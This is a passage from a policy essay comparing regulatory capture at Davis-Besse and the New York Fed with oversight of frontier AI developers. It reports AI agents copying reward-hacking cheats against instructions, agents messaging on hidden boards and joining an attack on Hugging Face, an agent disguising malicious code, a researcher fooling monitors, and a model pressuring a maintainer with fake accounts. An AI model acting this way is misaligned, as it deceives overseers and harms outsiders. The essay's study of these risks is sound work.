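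Visiting inspectors from the regional office also failed to connect the symptoms, as did peer reviewers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute's teams evaluate each plant and include experienced staff from other plants. These reviewers weren't used to Davis-Besse, but they worked in an industry that shared the plant staff's view of boric acid. Robert Ebeling found a similarly shared view of seals in solid rocketry.

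In France, by contrast, the national utility had responded to cracked nozzles by replacing its reactors' lids. An inspector trained there might have been more alarmed. The task force found that NRC staff had often overlooked foreign experience or thought it didn't apply to American plants.

### Why the plant kept running

In spring 2001, a plant in South Carolina found a more dangerous kind of crack, which runs around a nozzle and could cause it to break off. The NRC asked the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant refueled the following spring. NRC staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but after the company supplied more information, they let the plant run until February 16 with extra precautions.

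The NRC's Inspector General investigated this decision and reported in December 2002 that the agency had made it largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also criticized the agency for demanding something close to absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended the staff's decision as a technical judgment about risk. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and it paid $28 million.

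### How much familiarity explains

The task force blamed three failures. The NRC and the industry hadn't learned from earlier leaks, the Davis-Besse plant hadn't given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC hadn't put together what it knew about the plant. All three could have happened even if no inspector had grown too close to the people there.

In November 1997, the average resident inspector had been at the same site for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1, according to Callan. The GAO had found that it took one or two years to get to know a plant fully. The tenure figures are national averages from before the worst of the corrosion, and the residents at Davis-Besse may have been different. Still, a typical resident was about as likely to know too little about the plant as to have become too used to it.

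Regional specialists and peer reviewers, who were strangers to the plant, missed the problem too. This is the best evidence that the inspectors' familiarity with the plant was not the main cause. If it had been, the outsiders should have been more suspicious, but they held the same reassuring theory. People throughout the industry had become used to boric acid, and moving inspectors from one American plant to another would have done little to change that.

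Workload made the problem worse. Davis-Besse lacked one of its resident inspectors for part of the late 1990s, while the regional office was busy with plants that had worse records. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. But workload probably mattered less than the belief that the deposits were harmless, since even a busy inspector who understood the photograph would surely have made time for it.

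Weak follow-up was more important. At least twice before, leaks at Davis-Besse had corroded steel parts more than staff expected. The NRC also relied on plants to run good programs for controlling boric acid corrosion, but did not check how well they worked. Nobody had the job of considering the rust, the clogged filters, the earlier incidents and the test results together, though someone who did might have worked out what was happening.

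Pressure to keep the plant running explains the last 47 days, from December 31 to February 16, better than it explains the years before. The cavity was already there when FirstEnergy argued for more time. Commercial pressure probably contributed earlier too, because the plant's managers repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. But the inspectors' more basic failure was that they saw rust and judged it unimportant.

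Senior NRC managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Yet in 2005 the agency revised its manual to emphasize that inspectors should not track or look for trends in minor problems, and that instruction still applies. It is meant to keep inspectors focused on serious risks, and the company is supposed to track minor problems itself. An exception lets inspectors consider minor problems in a six-monthly review of trends. But gradual deterioration often consists of problems that each look minor, and at Davis-Besse the company's own tracking was one of the things that failed.

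### A new examiner at Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks, partly through examiners who work in the banks' own offices. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, were afraid to contradict their bosses, and watered down their conclusions to reach a consensus. One employee told him they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

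Three weeks is far quicker than the roughly six months police recruits took to change. But it is one employee's impression, and the people the employee watched may have arrived already inclined to defer. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire experts who weren't afraid to ask difficult questions, and that it encourage them to speak up.

Carmen Segarra seemed to fit that description. She was a lawyer who had worked on compliance at several banks, and the New York Fed hired her in autumn 2011 as a specialist examiner at Goldman Sachs. After looking at how the bank had handled several deals, she concluded that it had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, about seven months after she started.

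Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change this conclusion and fired her because she refused. The New York Fed said it dismissed her for poor performance, not for raising concerns about any bank. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, had pointed out to her that the bank's code of conduct contained a section labeled as a conflicts policy. Segarra argued that the section fell well short of what the guidance required. Goldman maintained that it had adequate policies.

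Segarra sued in 2013 under a law that protects people who report violations at banks. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, ruling that the law required her to allege a violation of a law or regulation and that the Fed's guidance was only advice. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015, so there was never a trial on why the New York Fed had fired her.

Before leaving, Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014. In one, the examiners had just questioned Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that Silva considered legal but "shady." One examiner worried that if they seemed too critical, Goldman might be less willing to tell them about such deals in future.

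The recordings don't settle who was right about Segarra's work, and journalists chose the excerpts. She might have been right about Goldman and still been difficult to work with, or too quick to judge a complicated bank. But the remark about Santander doesn't depend on her version of events. In it, an examiner with broad legal powers to demand information spoke as if the bank were providing it as a favor and might stop.

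### Access and distance

Regulators station inspectors on site because access improves with time. A resident learns how the equipment normally behaves, which records to ask for and which employees will speak frankly. If this takes one or two years, as the GAO found, a resident with a three-year limit spends a third to two-thirds of the tour learning the plant. With a ten-year limit, the share is 10 to 20 percent.

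Meanwhile, residents lose their distance, probably faster than any of the NRC's limits has allowed for. If they lose it about as quickly as Florida's restaurant inspectors did, most of it is gone within a year, around the time they are becoming useful. Leaving after seven years rather than ten would then make little difference to how freshly they saw the plant.

The limit does affect how often a new inspector arrives. If a plant's two residents serve full terms and start at different times, a new one arrives every five years under a ten-year limit and every three and a half years under a seven-year limit. The manual for fuel plants recommends that the new resident overlap with the departing one for about three months. This overlap carries the same risk as shadowing does for audit partners.

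Legal powers can ease the trade-off, because an inspector who can walk into any room doesn't need the managers' goodwill. Powers are less useful when the inspector doesn't know something exists. The Fed could have demanded any document about the Santander deal, but it first had to learn of the deal.

A regulator could also have residents collect evidence and people with more distance help interpret it. At Davis-Besse, a corrosion expert who knew about the four-inch test results might have understood the photograph without visiting the plant. A government that stationed evaluators inside AI companies could divide the work the same way. This works only if residents also pass on what they consider unimportant, because their judgment of what is important is in doubt.

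The NRC is moving to rely more on its resident inspectors. It says that two will remain at each operating reactor site while inspections by regional teams become smaller and less frequent. One of those teams checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems, which was a central weakness at Davis-Besse. The commissioners have decided that this team should visit every three years, with two fewer members. NRC staff estimated that the changes as a whole would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent, and said that oversight would remain effective. Residents will therefore have fewer outside colleagues who might question what they have come to accept.

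## New employees at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers get newcomers without planning to because they hire so quickly, whereas the NRC has to move inspectors between plants to get an outsider's view of each one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently written in late 2023, put the number at 300, so at most 6 percent of the 2026 staff could have worked there then.

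OpenAI had 770 people at about the same time. It had 4,500 by March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026).

### How many people remember

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers. Fortune (2025) and Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) report retention results from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which measured how many recruits were still with a company two years after joining.

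| Developer | Yearly growth in researchers and engineers since 2022 | Hires per departure | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Meta | no figure | 3 (2025) | 64% |

Figures for xAI are scarcer. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) counts xAI only as part of a group of six developers and leaves out Meta's AI lab because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately from the rest of Meta.

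Suppose a developer growing at this kind of rate starts the year with 1,000 people, loses 100 of them and ends the year with 2,000. It must have hired 1,100 people, so 55 percent of its staff have been there less than a year. If it doubles again the next year and a tenth of the remaining original staff leave, it ends with 4,000 people, of whom only 810, about 20 percent, were there at the start of the first year.

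Losing 10 percent of staff a year is a realistic assumption. Anthropic's retention figure implies a loss of just over 10 percent, and SignalFire puts the rate for engineers at the largest technology companies at about 9 percent. OpenAI's retention figure implies about 18 percent, but using that rate changes the results only slightly, to 59 percent and 17 percent. Growth affects the results much more. At a developer with DeepMind's growth and retention, about 30 percent of staff would be in their first year, and after two years nearly half would have been there at the start.

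If growth is steady, the calculation also implies that the typical employee has been there about ten months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates about nine months for Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

About a third of the staff in this example would be in their first six months, when police recruits still differed from the veterans, so a large share would have a fairly fresh view. But if the company's exception to its logging rule is two years old, 80 percent of the staff have never worked there without it.

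### What people noticed when they joined

Calvin French-Owen worked as an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). The company grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 in that time, and in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, French-Owen writes that he was in "the top 30% by tenure" after about a year. If a tenth of the original 1,000 had left, the remaining 900 would be 30 percent of 3,000, which matches his figure.

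French-Owen compared OpenAI's beginnings to Los Alamos because the company started as a group of scientists and tinkerers. It then produced a hugely popular consumer app by accident, and later wanted to sell to governments. He also thought it resembled the early Meta, with unfinished infrastructure and a desire to move very quickly. *Calvin’s reflections on OpenAI*, a blog post, quotes him on this and on the many OpenAI engineers who had come from Meta, adding that most of those he saw working on infrastructure were strong. He was comparing OpenAI with a consumer internet company, where haste is ordinary, so an engineer from aviation might have described the same office very differently.

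Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI, for a total of three years at the two companies. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he accused both of "gambling with our lives," according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but was afraid that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Coxon did say that people in the field had got used to AI models recognizing when someone is testing them, which was once science fiction and had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." He could make that comparison because he had been in the industry for three years. A recruit from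 outside might have assumed that models had always done this.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly shared Coxon's alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon may have differed from his colleagues mainly in how he acted on his concerns.

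Long-serving staff at Google DeepMind were well placed to see how the lab had changed. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Many of these people have left, including 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

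These accounts prove very little. French-Owen and Coxon are two people out of several thousand, and both chose to write publicly when they left. Their accounts don't cover recruits who settled in without comment, or who raised a concern and then dropped it. Neither man describes a practice that would help a leader gain unaccountable power, so their accounts also can't show whether a recruit would recognize one.

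Luu's essay *Normalization of deviance* gives a broader but equally informal picture, based on anecdotes from many technology companies. According to Luu, companies that focus on growth in their early years tend to keep neglecting risk after they have a lot to lose. Engineers who arrive from places with careful practices are shocked and try to fix things. Many leave when they can't, while others adjust. The programmer Julia Evans described to Luu a pattern in which a new person is horrified by a problem and longer-serving colleagues say they know about it and are concerned too. The new person then gets used to the problem and gives the same answer to the next recruit.

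Hubinger's reply to Coxon somewhat resembles the experienced employees' answer, but he gave it in public, and it concerned an unsolved research problem that a company can't fix just by changing a habit.

### Recruits from similar places

Many people who join a frontier developer come from another one. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Nolan. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among Anthropic's recruits.

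Such a person could notice that one developer is laxer than another, just as Bolsin noticed that operations took longer in Bristol than in London. They are less likely to question a practice all the developers share. The peer reviewers who visited Davis-Besse came from other American nuclear plants and shared its relaxed view of boric acid. In software, after Luu wrote that a project could easily avoid breaking its code several times a week, the most common response from other programmers was that he must work with superstars.

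*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff and that its hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment. Experienced recruits are probably harder to persuade than beginners. But few places outside the frontier developers offer experience building frontier models.

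Developers also choose people who believe in what they are doing. According to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said shortly before the company's stock market listing that it cares about cultural fit as well as technical skill, and prefers people with small egos who work well in teams and want to serve the public good. Recruits like these may object quickly if the company neglects safety, since safety may be why they came. But someone who thinks the world will be safer if this developer stays ahead can easily justify a shortcut. Coxon told Mills that people at times seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this could help them justify pushing ahead.

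### What recruits can see and what they stand to lose

Recruits can't object to practices they never see. OpenAI planned to assign many of its new staff to product development and sales, where they would have little reason to check who can use an internal model without being logged. Secrecy can also make people afraid to ask questions. Luu describes a company that told recruits at orientation that it fires leakers. Afterward, some employees were afraid to forward an email about health insurance to a spouse.

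High pay gives people another reason to keep quiet. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in one quarter, or about $107,000 per person per month, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. OpenAI's British arm spent about £2.3 million on each of its 110 staff in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards, according to Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. These figures are employer costs, so they overstate take-home pay.

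The timing of share awards makes the problem worse. Coxon said that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Recruits therefore have the most reason to avoid trouble while the place still looks strange to them. Coxon left two months before his first shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could probably afford the loss better than someone in a first job.

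Confidentiality terms can also silence people after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox reported it.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or a manager, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

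A new salesperson who learned that the chief executive's team had stopped logging its model use would probably not qualify for whistleblower protection. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and gradually loosening internal rules may not break any law. Carmen Segarra's case against the New York Fed failed for a similar reason, because the court treated the guidance she had relied on as advice.

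Anthropic's employees may also have some formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes a special class of stock that gives employees other than the founders votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that chooses most of the company's directors. Employees could refuse to support the founders in a dispute with the trust. But if recruits receive these shares soon after joining, and Kedrosky's estimate is right, more than half of the voters would be judging a change without having seen how the company worked a year earlier.

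### Asking recruits what surprised them

An employer could collect new employees' first impressions before they fade. French organizations use a *rapport d'étonnement*, or astonishment report, in which a recruit describes what surprised them most there. James Allen of the consulting firm Bain learned of the practice, mistranslated as "shock report," from company founders in Shanghai, who asked each senior recruit for one, usually after 100 days.

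Allen recommends the practice but doesn't test whether it works. His one example is a little discouraging for anyone who wants an outside view, because the founders of one company used what newcomers had noticed to make later newcomers fit in better. The reports showed that the founders weren't passing on their passion to newer staff, and the founders responded by regularly telling recruits the company's history.

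After a hundred days, recruits may have stopped noticing some things. Florida's restaurant inspectors lost most of their extra attentiveness after one visit, even though they didn't work alongside the staff. A developer could ask for a short report after two weeks and another after 100 days, then see what the second left out. If a recruit mentions the missing logs only in the first report, someone can ask whether the recruit learned a good reason for the practice or just stopped thinking about it.

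Both junior and senior recruits should write reports, which should go to someone who doesn't run the practices they describe. A company with 5,300 staff that grew as in the earlier calculation would have about 2,900 people in their first year, enough for some 56 reports a week. With that many reports, the company could count how often the same surprise came up and pass on the totals without revealing who had said what. A falling count would be hard to interpret, because the company might have fixed the problem or might have started hiring from places that have the same one.

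### Old promises with dates on them

Recruits can't describe in their astonishment reports how a company has changed, because they don't know what it used to do. According to Luu, engineers at Google once tried to hide internal monitoring pages by adding a "z" to their addresses, a very weak form of security. Several people who joined later vehemently denied that this had ever happened.

Recruits can read old documents, though. An employer could give them, on their first day, the rules on access to models from one and three years ago, the safety policy from an earlier release, and any public promises from the same period. After a month, it could ask them where current practice differs. In the example of the chief executive's team, a recruit who had read the original rule that everyone's use is logged might notice the exemption. A colleague who had read only the current rule would find that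 the company was following it.

The documents are most useful if they are specific. According to Fortune, Anthropic has announced steps to put safety ahead of speed whenever they conflict, but a recruit in 2028 would find it hard to tell whether the company had put safety first. The recruit could more easily check the registration filing's statement that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its directors.

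Some of the material is already public, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to publish any major change to it, with reasons, within 30 days. Rules about who inside the company can do what with its models may never be published, so the company would have to keep past versions of those itself. Its leaders shouldn't choose which versions recruits see, because they could leave out embarrassing ones. A fixed rule, such as showing recruits every version in force one and three years ago, would prevent this.

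Nobody seems to have tested this idea on recruits. Schotter and Sopher's results on advice from predecessors are a reason to let recruits read before their colleagues explain things, but Florida's inspectors became less attentive even though they had a written standard. A list of differences would also include many sensible changes, because a company of 5,300 people can't work the way it did with 300, and someone would still have to judge which changes were dangerous.

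### Whether AI agents could take the newcomer's place

AI agents now do much of the work at these companies. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. New human employees therefore see a shrinking share of what happens at the company, while an agent could read all of it. A new session of a model also starts with no colleagues and no memory of the company's habits, unless somebody supplies them.

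*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems they could not pass honestly because one of the tests was faulty. Their instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

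Approval seems to have been a large part of why agents copied the cheat, because they copied the same cheat far more often when the record labeled it as accepted. But a teammate's cheat also gave them a method that worked when every honest solution failed, and most copied it even when it was labeled as rejected, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of permission from that of imitation.

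Replacing the agent once was also enough to remove most of the effect. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70 percent of the time on a new problem in the same session, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if the predecessor had not. In Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, by contrast, the exaggeration lasted for several generations of people. But the fresh agent had not seen the record of accepted work. An agent that reads such a record is more like a recruit learning from colleagues, and in Vaid's teams nearly all of those agents adopted the practice immediately.

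The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent warned the team, 82 percent of agents cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20 percent if the cheat was unlabeled.

The results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results may not apply to an agent that sees an unlogged account or a missing signature.

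A developer might use AI agents as newcomers. It could give a fresh agent the old access rules and this month's access logs and ask where they differ, without showing it which exceptions managers had approved. People could look at the approvals afterward. The developer should use several models, because copies of one model would probably miss the same things. At least one model should come from another company, since an insider who had planted a hidden loyalty in the developer's own model could also have trained it to overlook the evidence. For the same reason, the chief executive's team should not choose the models, write their instructions or be the only people who receive the results.

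## Outside reviewers and auditors at frontier AI developers

Outsiders already examine frontier AI developers, mostly by invitation. The best-documented visit followed a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in three investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to work for METR. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they could see and ask, and what OpenAI could remove.

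### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to address questions and gaps they had raised. At first they had records of about 285 agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the last visit, a broader search had brought the number to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

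METR took no payment, as is its standard policy, but it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing services for free. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, June 26 to July 13. The two agreed on seven questions, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could describe the general terms of the visit and state at the top of its report whether the redactions had removed anything important. It stated that they had not, except where noted.

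METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two attackers. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already told a security conference on August 5 that the agents had used a secret message board. OpenAI's staff were also still investigating when METR arrived. METR gave the public a lot of new information, but it is unclear how much of it was new to OpenAI.

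The agreed scope left out the questions that matter most for normalization of deviance. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. If staff knew this at the time and carried on, the case would resemble NASA's acceptance of the first eroded O-rings. METR could not look into this because the scope excluded events before June 26, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the attack. An investigator with a wider remit could have asked who received those warnings and what they did next.

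Commenters on the forum LessWrong disputed that the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was independent. One pointed out that OpenAI could remove what it disliked and could decline to invite METR next time. METR partly concedes this, writing that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it knew a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An examiner from the New York Fed had a similar worry about Goldman Sachs, even though the Fed, unlike METR, had legal powers to demand information.

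The investigators also depended on AI agents to do most of the reading. Even if all three had read for ten hours a day for the six days, they would have had about eight minutes for each agent in the incident, and many of the records ran to millions of tokens (a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words). The agents they used for reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model which about 5 percent of the agents in the incident had also run on.

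METR found that this model often took the side of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to some code, and the summary did not make the deception clear. METR had a second AI agent check the summary, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A human newcomer who accepts a practice because colleagues have approved it makes a similar mistake. The investigators caught this example but expect they missed others.

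### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

At Anthropic, METR has mostly reviewed written arguments. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed drafts with and without redactions and agreed with the assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it published METR's review together with one by its own staff.

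METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR was more critical of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even with the changes Anthropic planned to make.

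In the clearest case of an outsider finding a weakness, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher played the part of an agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

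METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. This made it possible to compare several companies over the same month, much as Bristol's figures were more informative alongside those of other hospitals.

None of this was compulsory. The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's directors can also request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

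### A government tester

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't need income from developers, but it relies on them to voluntarily let it test unreleased models. OpenAI described one such arrangement in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The company gave the institute private details of its protections against biological misuse, and the institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in them.

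The institute had a serious lapse of its own in July 2026, when it left internet access on during a security test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Testers can also get used to risky working conditions, so a public body that tests dangerous models needs someone to review its own precautions.

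| | METR at OpenAI | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | OpenAI | Anthropic | The institute, if the developer agrees |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing services | No fee, under METR's standard policy | Public money |
| Access | About 1,300 agents' records and nine researchers | Unredacted reports and other private material | Varies, and sometimes includes unreleased models |
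| Scope | Seven agreed questions about one incident | Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk | Dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them |
| Publication | METR published, and OpenAI could redact | METR published, and Anthropic redacted its own reports | The institute and developers publish selected results |
| Earlier contact | Tests of OpenAI's models since early 2023 | Tests of Anthropic's models since early 2023 | Published tests of both companies' models since 2024 |

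METR has therefore known both companies for more than three years. Its criticism of Anthropic's research-risk report is some evidence that it hasn't become too agreeable, but that review covered a different question from METR's earlier, more favorable reviews. Nobody has compared METR's findings with those of a reviewer seeing the same material for the first time.

### What the White House accord requires

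On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the two-page accord, as summarized in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

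The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, according to Duball. The text allows that governments might eventually turn the commitments into law.

The companies added dates after meeting the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

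The accord uses the word "independence" without defining it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't say who is qualified to do the audits or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could assess controls it helped design. An auditor could also agree to a narrow scope and produce a favorable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is valid.

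The four commitments contain no rules on payment, rotation or publication, and the December statement added none. The companies hire the auditors and will presumably pay them too, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. A company could keep the same auditor for twenty years, or replace a critical one after a single report, as Olympus seems to have done. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the public has no right to see the findings.

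The government could still fill these gaps. In October the task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force had 120 days for its own work. If that period began at its October 15 meeting, it ends on February 12, 2027, six weeks after the companies should have chosen their auditors.

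The administration has also drawn up a framework for developers to volunteer their advanced models for government review. Before briefing the companies on the framework, the White House would not say whether it planned to publish it (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). A government reviewer wouldn't depend on the developer's fees, but if the framework's terms stay secret, outsiders can't tell how thorough a review was.

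### Codes, laws and bills

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to testing the models themselves. They can skip the outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. They send the results to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where one is needed to reduce the risk. The code also suggests that an internal audit team assure the board that the company manages risks properly. It sets no limit on how long a developer can use the same evaluator.

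California's SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. The largest developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and their reports on new models must say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Legislators removed from the bill a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure, although it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds this pattern across US states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that matched what companies already did became law.

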